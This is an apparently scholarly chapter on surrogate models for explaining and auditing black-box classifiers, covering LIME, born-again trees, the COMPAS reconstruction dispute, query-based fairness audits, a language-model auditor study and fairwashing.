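When the target is an ensemble of decision trees, such as a random forest, a single tree can match it on every possible input. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, borrowed the term "born-again" from Breiman and Shang and looked for the smallest tree functionally equivalent to a given ensemble.

Suppose a lender uses three one-split trees and approves an application if at least two of them vote for it. The first votes yes if income is above 0, the second if income is above 1, and the third if debt is below 0. The two income thresholds and one debt threshold divide applicants into 3 × 2 = 6 rectangular cells. The vote is the same everywhere inside a cell, so checking the six cells covers every applicant. The shallowest equivalent tree first splits on whether debt is below 0. If it is, the tree approves applicants with income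 above 0. Otherwise, it approves those with income above 1.

The algorithm of Vidal and colleagues finds such trees by dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem first and reuses the answers. A block of cells that all get the same decision needs no splits. For any other block, the algorithm tries every threshold and takes the one that gives the shallowest result:

depth(block) = 1 + min over thresholds of max(depth(left part), depth(right part)).

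The difficulty is the number of cells. Ten features with nine thresholds each give 10 billion cells and about 2.5 × 10^17 blocks. Vidal and colleagues prove that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, and so is checking that a proposed tree is equivalent to the ensemble. Their algorithm still found provably smallest trees for many real data sets by skipping blocks that can't improve the answer. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note more generally that NP-hard problems are often solvable in practice, citing evidence that solvers for one common class of these problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

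An exact tree has 100% fidelity whichever test inputs are used, but even the smallest one may still be too big to read. Its depth can equal the sum of the depths of all the trees in the ensemble, although Vidal and colleagues found that it was usually smaller. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* adds that exact trees contain many regions that don't help to classify actual records. These regions exist because the tree has to match the ensemble even where no real cases fall. The method also needs the ensemble's thresholds, which an outsider with only query access doesn't have.

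Neural networks don't usually divide their inputs into rectangular cells, so there may be no exact tree to find. *Towards a Theory of Model Distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) shows that when a network does in effect compute a small tree, a builder can recover it efficiently, provided that the tree's intermediate steps are linear functions of the network's internal activations. This method, too, requires access to the network's internals.

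### LIME and the local case

A builder who can't get a small and faithful global surrogate can settle for a local one. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, keeps its local linear surrogates readable by giving them only a few weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of an input x as the surrogate S that minimises

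L(T, S, π_x) + Ω(S).

The first term is the surrogate's error near x and the second is a penalty for complexity. To explain how a classifier labelled an email, LIME goes through these steps:

1. Describe the email by which words it contains, whatever representation the classifier uses internally.
2. Make several thousand altered copies by deleting random words.
3. Query the target on each copy z.
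4. Give each copy a weight π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ, the kernel width, sets how far the neighbourhood extends.
5. Fit a linear model that minimises the weighted squared error, Σ π_x(z) · (T(z) − S(z))², using at most K words.

The complexity penalty Ω enforces the limit of K words by being zero for up to K words and infinite above that. LIME satisfies it approximately, by first selecting K words with a method called the lasso and then fitting their weights. For images, it greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

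Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME gave weight to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy did not reveal this problem. The weights also help someone trying to steal the model, because they reveal more about it than its decision alone.

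Each explanation needs its own queries. In a timing test on a random forest with 1,000 trees, LIME used 5,000 samples and took under three seconds on a laptop. An outsider who paid for those queries would have to pay again to explain the next decision.

Ribeiro and colleagues identified two limits of their method. First, the chosen terms can't describe some behaviour. For example, if a classifier calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain why. Second, if the target is strongly curved even close to x, no linear surrogate will fit it well.

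The lender's formula with the extra term, z = −1 + x1 − x2 + 2·x1·x2, shows how the second limit depends on the size of the neighbourhood. If both inputs vary uniformly within a distance h of (0, 0), and every sample counts equally, the best linear surrogate is always −1 + x1 − x2. Its R² on the log-odds is 1/(1 + 2h²/3), which is 0.99 for h = 0.1, 0.60 for h = 1 and 0.14 for h = 3. The reader would see the same two weights in each case, and could not tell from the weights how well the surrogate describes the lender's formula.

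### Linear surrogates and complex targets

Recent tests suggest that LIME's default neighbourhood is too large. Its kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, or about 2.7 for 13 features, which Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) don't consider local in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*. They replaced the linear surrogate with a piecewise-linear one, which can bend at chosen points, and sampled directly from the neighbourhood instead of sampling widely and reweighting. Across five data sets and three kinds of target, these changes together cut the root mean squared error by an average of 64.8% compared with LIME.

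Much of that gain came from the sampling. LEMON, which keeps the linear surrogate but also samples directly from the neighbourhood, had already cut LIME's error by 47%. In one of LIME's worst results, for a neural network trained on wine data, its error in predicted probabilities rose from 0.064 in the smallest neighbourhood to 0.811 in the largest. A surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would be off by at most 0.5, and the best linear surrogate is at least as good as the best constant one. The linear form alone therefore can't explain an error of 0.811, so LIME must have fitted its weights to samples that represented the test region badly.

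Evidence is mixed on whether more complex models are harder for linear surrogates to approximate. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, found that the R² of linear surrogates often fell below 0.2 for neural networks with three or more hidden layers. Yet in their main experiments, on networks with four hidden layers, R² ranged from 0.24 for handwritten digits to 0.89 for diabetes progression across eight data sets. The number of layers is evidently a poor guide to how curved a network is around a particular input, so an auditor has to measure local fidelity for each explanation.

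Bouyahia and Kalogeratos proposed neural decision trees as local surrogates. These replace a tree's yes-or-no splits with gradual transitions and adjust all the splits together. Their R² ranged from 0.52 to 0.96, and they scored higher than linear surrogates on seven of the eight data sets. The exception was house prices in Ames, Iowa, where the linear surrogate scored 0.87 and the neural decision tree 0.71. On the breast cancer data, a linear variant of LIME with better sampling scored 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the neural decision tree and 0.53 for standard LIME.

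The more flexible surrogates can also be less stable. When Bouyahia and Kalogeratos repeated the explanations for the digits data with new random samples, the similarity between runs was 0.98 for linear surrogates and 0.82 for neural decision trees, where 1 means identical feature attributions up to scale. They argue that people can still read a neural decision tree by tracing a path from top to bottom, but they did not test this with people. The splits are gradual, so an input follows every path to some degree, and a single path gives only part of the surrogate's answer.

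## Auditing a closed model through a surrogate

The methods in the previous section let the builder choose what to send to the target model. Outside auditors often can't send it anything and have only a fixed set of past records to work from. A court, police force or lender may publish scores it has already assigned, along with some facts about each person and what happened to them later, but not let anyone score new cases.

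### Comparing scores with outcomes

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) audits a closed model by fitting two other models to the same records. The surrogate learns to predict the closed model's scores, and the outcome model learns to predict what happened, such as whether a borrower defaulted. Where the two differ, the closed model may be rating people as more or less risky than the recorded outcomes justify.

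Both models are additive and have the form

prediction = h0 + Σ h_i(x_i) + Σ h_ij(x_i, x_j).

Each h_i is a curve showing how much one input adds to the prediction at each of its values, and each h_ij does the same for a pair of inputs. The auditor can subtract one additive model from another curve by curve, whereas there is no obvious way to subtract one decision tree from another. If the surrogate's curve is above the outcome model's at some value, the target assigns more risk to that value than the outcomes do. For each difference, Tan and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval,

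difference ± 1.96 · √(Var(surrogate) + Var(outcome model) − 2·Cov),

and treat the difference as real if the interval excludes zero. The covariance term is there because both models learn from the same people, so an unusual sample can shift both curves together.

The two models also have to use the same scale. The Chicago police, for example, scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting, but the actual risk hardly changed with the score below 350 points and then rose steeply. Tan and colleagues transformed scores like this one to line up with the log-odds of the outcome before fitting the surrogate.

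The surrogate for the invented lender gives debt a weight of −1. If a model fitted to actual repayments gave debt a weight of −0.4, the lender would appear to penalise debt two and a half times as heavily as the repayment record supports.

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on two targets they already knew something about. One was a simple formula for predicting whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point each for two others. The surrogate recovered these weights and gave every other input a weight of 0. The other target was the Chicago score, for which the police had published 16 inputs and said the score used only eight of them. The surrogate gave no importance to the other eight, which included race and sex, although they helped predict shootings in the outcome model.

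### COMPAS and Lending Club

The best-known target in the study was COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10 that American courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and reported that the scores were biased against Black defendants.

The surrogate and the outcome model agreed on the effect of previous offences, and on the effect of age between 20 and 70. But the surrogate gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, while the youngest defendants appeared to have the highest risk in the outcomes. The surrogate also assigned more risk than the outcome model to African American defendants and to women, and less to white defendants and to men.

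Some of these differences are based on few people, since only 3% of the defendants were between 18 and 20. The outcomes are also an imperfect standard because, as Tan and colleagues note, they may reflect past discrimination against African Americans. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found an important problem in ProPublica's data sets on reoffending within two years, and *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) describes measurement biases and errors in such data sets more generally. Errors in the recorded outcomes distort the outcome model but not the surrogate, so they can create differences between the two that have nothing to do with COMPAS.

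In the outcome model for Lending Club, an online lender, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans made in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime mortgage crisis, than for later loans. The surrogate showed a much smaller difference between the two periods. Tan and colleagues suggest that Lending Club may have been slow to update its model as conditions changed, but they could not confirm this because they did not know the model's inputs or type.

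### Testing for missing inputs

Published records may also omit inputs that the target uses. Tan and colleagues test for this by comparing the errors of the two models. If the records omit drug use, but the score depends on it and it helps predict reoffending, both models will tend to make large errors about the same defendants, so their errors will be positively correlated. For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. For the other three targets, the interval included zero or came very close to it.

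The COMPAS surrogate's low fidelity also suggested that inputs were missing, because neither a more flexible model nor more data improved it much. The surrogate's root mean squared error was 2.01 points, which would be an R² of about 0.51 if COMPAS scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10. A random forest had an error of 2.02, and training the surrogate on 3,000 more people reduced its error only to 1.98.

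The test can only detect missing inputs that help to predict the outcome. If COMPAS used an input unrelated to reoffending, the two models' errors would not be correlated, so the auditor would miss an input that arguably shouldn't be in the score.

### The dispute over age and race

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argued that existing reconstructions of COMPAS were invalid because they lacked some of its inputs. Part of the score comes from ratings based on a questionnaire. Even after Rudin and colleagues added probation records to ProPublica's data, they had none of the 12 answers behind the work and education rating or the 10 behind the substance abuse rating.

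A surrogate compensates for a missing input by putting weight on whatever correlates with it. Suppose a score consists only of a substance abuse rating, which averages 3 in one group and 1 in another. An auditor who knows each person's group but not their rating will fit a surrogate with a weight of 2 on group membership, even though the score doesn't use it. Rudin and colleagues think an additive model is probably the right form for COMPAS, but their objection applies to additive surrogates as well as linear ones.

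Rudin and colleagues tried to recover only the effect of age in COMPAS. The system calculates a raw score, which can take any value, and then converts it to the 1-to-10 scale. The company's guide for practitioners gave the raw score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and three ratings. The researchers assumed that the ratings can only add to the score, and that they add nothing for a person with the lowest possible ratings. Under these assumptions, the lowest raw score at each age shows the effect of age. If the guide was right, a plot of these lowest scores against age would be a straight line.

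The scores fall with age along a curve. Each additional year lowers the raw general score by about 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.032 between 33 and 50, and by 0.021 after that. The violence score's decline slows more sharply, from 0.205 a year below age 22 to 0.025 a year above 48.

These estimates rest on people at the edge of the data, 100 for the general score and 92 for the violence score. They also assume that, at most ages, the data include at least one person with the lowest value on every rating and no earlier arrest. Rudin and colleagues could check this assumption fully for one of the five ratings, approximately for two, and not at all for the other two. They call their formula a conjecture and say that nobody outside the company can verify it.

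The shape of the age curve also affects conclusions about race. If the real relation is curved but a regression assumes a straight line, the regression can attribute part of age's effect to other inputs that correlate with age. Rudin and colleagues argue that this invalidates ProPublica's finding that being African American led to a higher score after controlling for criminal history and sex. After subtracting their age curve, they concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race, which is a weaker claim than that it does not.

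Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020), in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, used boosted trees as the surrogate, which can fit a nonlinear effect of age. They fitted the surrogate to ProPublica's COMPAS data and calculated feature attributions with SHAP. The average size of race's contribution was 0.05, compared with 0.01 after they shuffled race among the defendants. They took this as evidence that COMPAS was unfair. But shuffling also breaks any correlation between race and the missing questionnaire answers, so COMPAS could produce the same result by using those answers without using race.

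Northpointe, which owns COMPAS and is now called equivant, replied to Rudin and colleagues in 2020. Their rejoinder that year, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quotes the company as calling the guide's formula an informal description and saying that discussing variable transformations was beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues read this as a sign that COMPAS may transform age nonlinearly. If so, their conjecture about the shape was right, but the quoted statements don't give the actual curve.

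The company, equivant, also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, the effect of criminal history became somewhat clearer. Rudin and colleagues had also written that COMPAS used 137 variables. The company had already disputed that figure in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, saying that most of them describe a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. The rejoinder accepts that the violence score uses at most 26 variables.

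With query access, an auditor could have measured the effect of age by submitting the same questionnaire twice, changing only the age, and comparing the two scores. This would have required neither a surrogate nor guesses about missing inputs.

### When random queries are enough

Some audit questions need no surrogate even when the target is very complex. Suppose an auditor wants to know what share p of a group a lender approves. The auditor picks n members of the group at random, queries the lender's model on each and calculates the share approved, p̂. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

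Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

For an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 737.8.

The auditor therefore needs 738 queries, regardless of the type of model or the number of its inputs. This figure is cautious, since the usual normal approximation gives 385.

By the same inequality, an auditor needs 1,476 queries in each of two groups to estimate the difference between their approval rates to within 0.05. To estimate the approval rates of 20 groups, with 95% confidence that every estimate is within 0.05 of the true rate, the auditor needs 1,337 queries per group.

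The auditor could instead build a surrogate and calculate the group's approval rate from that. But to rely on the result, they would have to measure the surrogate's fidelity within the group, usually by querying the target on a random sample of the group's members. The target's answers would already give an estimate of the approval rate.

Random queries don't show an auditor why a group's approval rate is low, and the auditor can use them only to answer questions they thought to ask. According to Tan and colleagues, the main advantage of a readable surrogate is that an auditor can notice an odd curve for an input nobody suspected.

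### Tracking which models remain possible

If the auditor knows something about the target's form, a few well-chosen queries can replace hundreds of random ones. Suppose the lender approves everyone whose income is above some unknown cut-off, and the auditor has a list of incomes for the group. The auditor first queries the person with the median income. If the lender approves that person, it also approves everyone who earns more, so the approval rate is at least 50%. The auditor then keeps querying the person in the middle of the range where the cut-off could still be, which halves the range each time. After four queries, the possible approval rates span 6.25 percentage points, so an estimate at the midpoint is off by at most about 3.1 points.

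An audit can track the version space, the set of models of the assumed form that agree with every answer so far. Yan and Zhang (2022) developed a theory of such audits in *Active Fairness Auditing* for demographic parity, a fairness standard that compares approval rates between groups. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) describes one implementation for linear models. It finds one model in the version space with a large gap in approval rates and another with a small gap, then queries the target on an input where the two disagree. Either answer rules out one of them.

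Yan and Zhang also wanted audits to withstand manipulation. After an ordinary audit with 738 random queries, a dishonest lender could keep its decisions for those people and change them for everyone else. In the cut-off example, any cut-off that fits the four recorded answers gives an approval rate within the same 6.25-point range, so the lender can't move its rate outside that range without changing one of those answers or the form of its model.

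This reduction in queries depends on the assumed form being correct. Suppose the lender refuses the poorest 40% of the group and also the richest 20%, because it suspects them of overstating their income. The four queries would test people at the 50th, 25th, 37.5th and 43.75th percentiles of income, and all the answers would be consistent with a simple cut-off. The auditor would conclude that the approval rate is between 56% and 63%, when the actual rate is 40%. Random queries would probably reveal the error.

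An audit of this kind also collects information that would help someone copy the target. Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, note that the methods Yan and Zhang investigated first approximately reconstruct the target and then estimate the gap. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* penalizes an audit for each individual prediction it exposes, because an attacker could use these predictions for extraction.

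### Auditing language models

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) adapted the version-space method to language models that score texts. It measured fairness by the difference in AUC between two groups. For a hate speech classifier, AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

Nobody can list all the language models that agree with a set of answers, so the auditing method BAFA trains two surrogates based on BERT, a small language model. One is trained to maximise the AUC gap and the other to minimise it, with the aim of keeping both within 0.01 of the target's score on every text queried so far. BAFA then queries the target on the 16 texts where the surrogates disagree most and repeats the process. Its estimate is the midpoint between the surrogates' AUC gaps.

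Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on a hate speech classifier they had deliberately biased and on GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model they asked to infer people's occupations from short biographies. The table shows how many queries it took for the average error over 20 runs to fall below a given limit. Stratified sampling picks queries at random, with each group represented in proportion to its size.

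| Target | True AUC gap | Error limit | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech classifier | about 0.14 | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Hate speech classifier | about 0.14 | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 to 0.045 | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 to 0.045 | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |

These figures describe average errors, so they don't come with the 95% guarantee that Hoeffding's inequality provides. Under the bound that Hartmann and colleagues derive, a comparable guarantee for an AUC gap, with an error limit of 0.02, would require more than 80,000 texts per group. The 0.05 limit is also of little use for GPT-4.1-mini, because an auditor who sent no queries and reported no gap would be within 0.05 of the truth.

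BAFA's range of possible gaps was also much less reliable for GPT-4.1-mini, which differs from BERT much more than the hate speech classifier does. The range between the two surrogates contained the true gap in only 33% of rounds, compared with 95% for the classifier. It missed by about 0.01 on average, which is a lot when the gap itself may be only 0.02.

Hartmann and colleagues also trained a single surrogate to imitate the hate speech classifier and calculated the gap from the surrogate's scores. The surrogate ranked the comments much as the classifier did after a few hundred queries, but its estimate of the gap became reliable only after roughly 500 to 750. Earlier estimates often had the right direction but were far from the right size, so an auditor who looked only at overall fidelity would have trusted them too early. BAFA reached an average error of 0.02 with 144 queries, although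 each audit took about four to six hours on a powerful graphics processor.

### A language model as the auditor

A language model can also do the auditing. In their November 2026 preprint *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang tested whether GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, could find known flaws in medical models through queries alone.

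They used the records of a large stroke trial to train eight models, four types for each of two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. From each model they made three flawed copies, which gave 32 models, 24 of them with one planted flaw. There were three kinds of flaw:

- The model underestimates the risk of a subgroup by 1.0 in log-odds, which turns a risk of 50% into 27%.
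- A known risk factor has the opposite effect to the real one.
- The risk jumps up or down by 1.0 in log-odds at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times without knowing which were flawed. It had one tool, which ran the code it wrote and returned the target model's log-odds for any patients it invented. In each run, it had to write a surrogate formula and list the model's problems and any unexpected relationships. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging the answers before the first run.

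GPT-6 Astra's surrogates matched the models' log-odds for later patients with a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for an analyst's additive surrogates. But they had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's, and few clinicians could read a formula that long. Both sets of surrogates were least faithful to the neural networks, with an R² of 0.941 for GPT-6 Astra's and 0.925 for the analyst's.

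GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. Because the three runs on each model always agreed, the effective sample size is 24, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 80% to 99%.

A script that Liu and Yang designed to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24. They gave it a list of established risk factors, which GPT-6 Astra did not get. The instructions to GPT-6 Astra also named the three kinds, so the test doesn't show how well it would find a kind they didn't mention. The script itself used a simple surrogate. To decide whether a model treated a subgroup unusually, it fitted a formula with a separate effect for each input and measured how far the model's outputs for that subgroup departed from the formula.

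GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance, when they had expected at most 10% to fail. For a jump in risk or an unusual subgroup, the test required an average effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds. After seeing the results, Liu and Yang went back to the models and sorted the failed reports into three classes:

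| Result | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 434 | 40% |
| Failed: effect present on average, but below 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
| Failed: effect present for at least 5% of patients | 79 | 7% |
| Failed: effect not found | 164 | 15% |

On this reading, most of the failed reports described something real but small. Most of the 1,132 problems GPT-6 Astra reported were jumps in risk, and two of the four model types are made of such jumps. The explanation is plausible, but Liu and Yang chose the classes and their thresholds after seeing the results, so the 15% is weaker evidence than the 60%.

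In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw was first on the list. But an auditor can't simply trust the first item, because GPT-6 Astra also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on models without a planted flaw. The first problem it listed passed the test in six of those 21 runs, and Liu and Yang could not find it in the model in 11 of them.

The unexpected relationships were unreliable as medical findings. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 of them for the eight unaltered models, and 11% held in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. After Liu and Yang discarded those that didn't hold in the training data, 33% of the remainder held in later patients. For relationships found by an ordinary regression search and filtered in the same way, the figure was 30%.

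The study covers only one language model and one data set. GPT-6 Astra made a median of 12 tool calls per run, but each call could request predictions for many invented patients and returned exact log-odds. An outside auditor who pays for each prediction, or who sees only rounded probabilities, would have a harder task.

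## What a close match does not prove

A surrogate with 95% fidelity gives the same answer as the target 95% of the time, but not necessarily for the same reasons. The dispute over COMPAS and race was difficult partly because the auditors lacked some of the score's inputs. But a surrogate can misrepresent the target's reasons even when the auditor has every input.

### Two features that usually agree

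Suppose a lender refuses everyone with a foreign passport and approves everyone else. Its records also show who has a short credit history, but the lender ignores this. The two features agree for 95% of applicants, and an auditor fits a surrogate that refuses everyone with a short credit history. For 1,000 applicants, the results might be as follows:

| Foreign passport | Short credit history | Applicants | Target | Surrogate |
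|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 180 | Refuse | Refuse |
| No | No | 770 | Approve | Approve |
| Yes | No | 25 | Refuse | Approve |
| No | Yes | 25 | Approve | Refuse |

The models agree on 950 of the 1,000 applicants, so fidelity is 95%. The auditor could still see that the surrogate refuses 88% of applicants with foreign passports and 3% of the others. But the auditor would attribute this to credit history, when the lender is selecting by nationality.

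Now suppose the auditor changes the credit history on every application and leaves the passport unchanged. None of the lender's 1,000 answers change, but all of the surrogate's do. The two models then agree on only 50 applications, so fidelity is 5%.

Fidelity on observed inputs and fidelity on deliberately changed inputs are therefore separate measurements. To measure the first, the auditor compares T(x) with S(x) on applicants' unaltered data. To measure the second, the auditor changes x to x′ and compares the effects, T(x′) − T(x) and S(x′) − S(x). Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) found in *Surrogate Fidelity* that language models also tend to agree more on answers than on the effects of changing an input.

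Only 50 of the 1,000 original records distinguish the two rules. If passport and credit history always agreed, the auditor could not tell the rules apart with any number of records. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) uses a case like this to prove that a surrogate with 100% fidelity can rely on a different feature from the one the target uses.

Treating a surrogate as an explanation can also make the target model look worse than it is, because a surrogate can rely on race when its target doesn't. This may have happened with COMPAS. For this reason, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

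### Many surrogates with the same fidelity

The auditor in the lending example could also have fitted either of these surrogates:

- Refuse applicants who have both a foreign passport and a short credit history.
- Refuse applicants who have at least one of the two.

Each rule's decisions differ from the lender's for 25 applicants, so both have 97.5% fidelity and the auditor can't use fidelity to choose between them. Under the "both" rule, an applicant with a foreign passport can get a loan by building up a longer credit history, but under the "at least one" rule, a longer history makes no difference to that applicant.

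The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many models perform almost equally well while relying on different features. Vidal and Ferry see this as an opportunity for model builders, who can choose a simpler or fairer model without losing accuracy. But someone who has the same choice among surrogates can also choose what the surrogate appears to reveal about the target. Even an honest auditor may extract a different tree each time, as happened with the diabetes forest.

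### How readers judge a faithful surrogate

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how much this choice affects people's trust. They built a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. The model used race and gender, which the law students they surveyed most wanted to exclude, but not previous time in jail or missed court dates, which the students most wanted to include.

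The researchers then showed 41 of the students either the model or one of three surrogates, and asked whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| Shown to the student | Fidelity | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Surrogate 1 | 97.3% | No | No | 70% |
| Surrogate 2 | 98.9% | Yes | Yes | 10% |
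| Surrogate 3 | 98.2% | No | Yes | 88% |

The surrogates' fidelities are within 1.6 percentage points of each other, but the share of students who trusted the model ranges from 10% to 88%. Only about ten students saw each version, so the difference between 70% and 88% may be one or two people. The difference between versions with and without race and gender is much too large for that explanation, and students also cited those two features in their written reasons. They gave these answers even though the instructions warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

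Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students explore the model through different explanations, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that readers do better when they can choose what to ask.

### How fair a surrogate can look

A company could use this freedom to make an unfair model look fair. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) coined the term in its title for promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values such as fairness.

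A surrogate with 95% fidelity can hide most of a large gap between groups, as in the earlier example of a group that made up 6% of applicants. But such a surrogate might be too complicated to pass as an explanation, so Aïvodji and colleagues looked for short rule lists that could also hide a gap. One of their target models used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and it had a gap of 13 points between men and women. They found a rule list with a gap of 5.8 points and 90.8% fidelity. For a model of reoffending trained on ProPublica's data, they reduced the apparent racial gap from 17 points to 8.0, but fidelity was only 74.8%, low enough to make a careful auditor suspicious.

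It was even easier to make explanations of single decisions look fair. The researchers selected 2,634 women whom the census model had rejected and whose neighbourhood of similar people showed a gap of more than 5 points. For each woman, they found a rule list that gave the same decision and had no gap in that neighbourhood. This is a weak test of fidelity, because the rule list only had to match the model's decision for that one woman.

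Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, extended the work to four data sets and four measures of unfairness. They found logistic regressions less than half as unfair as their targets, with the following fidelity:

| Data | Target's gap in positive predictions between groups | Surrogate's fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 16 to 17 points | above 92% |
| Bank marketing | 9 to 10 points | above 96% |
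| COMPAS | 24 to 28 points | above 81% |
| Credit card default | 2 to 3 points | above 90% |

The credit card result is not very informative, because there was almost no gap to hide in those targets. Fidelity was lowest for COMPAS, which had the largest gaps.

Testing such a surrogate on new people may not expose it, because its fidelity and unfairness were about the same as before. The surrogates also remained faithful to models they were not designed to explain, which is not very surprising, since models trained on the same data usually agree on most cases. In one case with the income data, fidelity was 95% for the original neural network and 93% to 95% for three other types of model. A company could therefore update its model and keep using the old explanation.

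Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring the range of unfairness among surrogates with a given fidelity. If surrogates with 95% fidelity can have unfairness gaps from 2 to 17 points, a company that presents one with a gap of 2 points has shown very little about its own model's fairness. The range was wider for the income data than for COMPAS, so fairwashing is easier on the income data. An auditor who has the target's decisions can calculate the range without the company's help.

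A provider can also give auditors and customers different answers, and an auditor with no other source of answers can miss the deception, as *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) shows.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin argues that nobody should use a surrogate to explain a black-box model when a decision has serious consequences. If the explanation were completely faithful to the model, it would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original. Otherwise, it is wrong for some inputs. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user who doesn't know which cases make up the other 10% can't trust either the explanation or the model.

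Rudin's argument that a perfect explanation makes the original model unnecessary works well when an exact surrogate is readable. If a lender's random forest is equivalent to a tree with five splits, the lender might as well use the tree. But an exact tree can be too large to read. The argument also requires more than 100% fidelity on real applicants, because a surrogate can achieve that by using a different feature that always agrees with the target's among those applicants.

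Her argument about imperfect explanations is too strong for some audits. An auditor who has the target's decision on a case can check whether the surrogate agrees. For questions about groups, the auditor can bound the error in advance by measuring fidelity in each group. Neither check can establish that the surrogate correctly explains the target's decisions.

Rudin's alternative is to use models that people can read from the start. She says she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a black box. Her example is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted reoffending in Broward County about as accurately as COMPAS. For certain high-stakes decisions, she proposes banning black boxes wherever an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least requiring reports of how accurate readable models are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes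 a stricter version in which the deployer has to prove that no such model exists. It adds that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for these decisions.

An outside auditor can agree with Rudin and still need a surrogate, because outsiders don't choose which model a lender or court uses. Her proposals are for lawmakers and the organisations that buy or build models. A readable model doesn't help an auditor if its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be readable if it were not proprietary. Her objection limits what an auditor can claim from a surrogate, but it doesn't give them another way to describe a model already in use.

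### Changing the inputs

The auditor of the passport lender can use the paired test suggested earlier for age in COMPAS, provided they have query access. The test would show that the lender's answer changes when only the passport changes, but not when only the credit history does.

Some methods of building surrogates make changes like these. TREPAN draws each feature separately, which breaks the link between passport and credit history. If each feature keeps its overall frequency of 20.5%, the two differ in about 33% of the generated applications instead of 5%. A tree fitted to the lender's answers would then split on the passport. LIME also changes inputs. Auditors who have only published records, as with COMPAS, can't use either method.

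Changing one feature at a time can miss reasons that overlap. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a foreign passport or a short credit history. For the 180 applicants with both, changing either feature alone would not reverse the refusal, so neither would seem to matter. The auditor could test every combination, but with 20 yes-or-no features that would take 2^20 queries (more than a million) for one applicant.

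A target can also use race without having it as an input, for example by inferring it from postcodes. Changing the race recorded on an application would then have no effect. The auditor would also have to change the postcode and then judge whether the lender had a legitimate reason to use it.

### Comparing errors between groups

Reporting fidelity separately for each group makes it harder to hide a gap behind a high average. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) presents FRAUD-Detect, a more detailed check for fairwashing that needs only the two models' decisions for the people who requested the audit.

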